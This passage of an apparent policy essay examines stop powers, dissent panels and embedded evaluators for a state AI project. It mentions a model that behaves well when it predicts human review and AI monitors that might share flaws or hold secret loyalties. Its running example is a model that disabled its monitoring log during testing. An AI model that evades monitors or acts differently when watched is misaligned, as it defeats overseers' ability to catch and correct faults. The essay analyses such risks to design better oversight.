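- **Staying long enough.** Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Apollo's six evaluators will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A worker who noticed a fault in the fifth month would have nobody to tell. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from a research center on AI governance, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter.

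An evaluator's main job is to assess models, not to take complaints from staff. Congress would have to authorize him to receive them, or the engineer might break the secrecy rules by telling him something outside the evaluator's assignment. His great advantage over an ordinary inspector general is that he could understand the test and perhaps repeat it that afternoon. But he could not make anyone act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. In a state project, his findings could at least trigger a panel.

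### Sabotage, false alarms and lost time

Hastings-Woodhouse cites precedents from other dangerous industries for letting junior staff interrupt work. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and airlines train junior crew members to challenge a captain. These examples support the general idea better than the details of a stop power for AI, because a car worker can usually see the defect, while experts may disagree for months about what a model's odd behavior means.

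A foreign agent, or an employee who thought the project should not exist, could sabotage it by stopping training under the pretense of a safety concern. But each stop would last only an hour without senior approval and would reveal who ordered it. A spy with access to the project could do far more harm by stealing the model's weights, and would be unlikely to want the attention a stop would attract. A group of employees could extend the stoppage by taking turns, which would be more of a problem. The project could address this by allowing only one stop for each fault unless someone had new evidence.

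Hastings-Woodhouse also describes an alternative in which staff can only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team must review the request quickly. This would nearly eliminate sabotage, but it would fail if the danger developed faster than the team could review the request. Some researchers worry that an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but thinks it would be hard to rule out in advance, so she considers the immediate halt the more cautious choice.

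For training runs, she is probably right, since people can restart a paused run. But if a model is guiding a military operation, people could die during an hour without it, and a saboteur could time a halt to do the most harm. For models in live use, a request to halt would be safer, as would a halt that switches users to an older system.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much time false alarms might take up. Suppose a project has 2,000 staff, and each has a 1-in-200 chance every year of stopping the main training run by mistake for one hour. That makes 10 mistaken stops and 10 lost hours a year, or about 0.1% of the time available. Over a decade, the project would lose about four days, which is less than it would lose from a single accident that closed it for a week.

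The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Hours lost a year |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Each stop takes another five hours to recover from | 60 |
| Each person's chance of a mistaken stop is 1 in 20 | 100 |
| One of the ten stops grows into a week-long pause | 177 |
| 100,000 AI agents can also stop the run, with the same error rate as staff | 510 |

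The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If a confusing alert appeared on everyone's screen, dozens might try to stop the run on the same day. And it counts only stops of one run, whereas a project might have several runs, or other work that cannot continue until the run is finished.

Under most of these assumptions, a short stop would do little to set the project back, unlike a long pause, which needs senior approval. Leaders who believe they are racing a rival will find even a week's stop hard to accept, but they may be wrong about the race. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious.

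Staff might also use the power too rarely. Even with legal protection, a technician may hesitate to stop a run worth millions of dollars because she would have to face her colleagues if she turned out to be wrong. If a year passes without a single stop, the project's leaders should ask whether staff are afraid to use the power. Drills would help. The State Department regularly practices sending CRITIC messages, which it aims to deliver in under ten minutes, and an AI project could rehearse a halt in the same way.

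### When AI systems do most of the research

All of these procedures depend on a person noticing that something is wrong, which becomes less likely as AI systems take over the research. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a 30-fold speed-up that could require 30 times as many hours of human review, or more. The same number of reviewers could then check only about one session in 30. If they chose sessions at random, they would have about a 3% chance of sampling a fault that occurred once, and about an even chance of sampling one that occurred 20 times at least once. A model that behaved well when it predicted a review would be even harder to catch.

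She would put a hard limit on how much the project's own models could accelerate its work. This is the most direct solution, but probably the least popular, because leaders would have to give up speed just as their models became able to provide it.

A smaller staff also means fewer people who might object. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample worked for the organization they reported. If each person who sees a fault has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 50 witnesses reports it is about 92%. With five witnesses, the chance falls to about 23%, and managers could easily work out who made the report.

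The remaining staff would also have less influence. Leaders listen to researchers partly because they need them. The threat to resign, which Hirschman considered a dissenter's strongest weapon, gives a dissenter little leverage if an AI system can take over her work the same day. Forethought therefore recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI systems could replace them, and that separate human teams control different stages of development.

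A state AI project could require named employees to sign each safety case after examining the evidence themselves, and protect anyone who refused. Leaders can ignore a memo, but they could not proceed without the signature. They could still replace an employee who refused with someone willing to sign, so the safety board would need to know about every refusal. The signature would also mean little if the signers had only read a summary written by the model they were approving.

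AI systems could raise some alarms themselves. Forethought suggests configuring them to alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. A project could also use a second model to catch safety faults by watching for logs that stop. This would restore some of the coverage human reviewers had lost, but the monitor might share the weaknesses of the model it watched. Forethought raises a similar problem with audits in a single leading project, where the AI auditors might have secret loyalties of their own. The last row of the table also suggests caution, so AI monitors should alert a person who can order a halt, at least until their false alarm rate is well known.

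### The missing log under this design

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the engineer's managers would have needed the safety board's approval before anyone used the model. If disabling a monitor had been on the list of reportable capabilities, the board would have known about the test and could have asked why the log stopped.

If the list left out the incident and the board approved the model without hearing about it, halting the model would probably be the wrong response. The right Hastings-Woodhouse describes applies to training runs and to extreme, imminent dangers, while this model has finished training and has dropped its log once. If the model schedules truck repairs, the engineer should file a dissent and leave it running until the panel takes its first look. If it can change software on military networks, halting it for an hour and switching to an older system would be reasonable,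 but the project would first have to extend the right to models in use.

She files a signed dissent on March 1. The panel repeats the test 200 times, and the log drops once. By March 15, the panel recommends that nobody use the model without a second record that the model cannot reach. Her managers might well accept this because it delays them by only a few days and they keep the model.

If a second record already existed in a compartment that a staff member could not access, a panel member with access could check it and tell her that the safeguard is adequate without describing it. She would have to trust his judgment, which is easier if she chose him herself.

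The panel would work the same way whether she was employed by the NSA, the Energy Department or a company. If her managers later punished her, her remedy would still depend on her employer, unless Congress had written one remedy for everyone in the project. If the safety board rejected the panel's advice, the intelligence committees would receive her dissent, the 200 test results and the board's reasons. The inspector general would already have the dissent.
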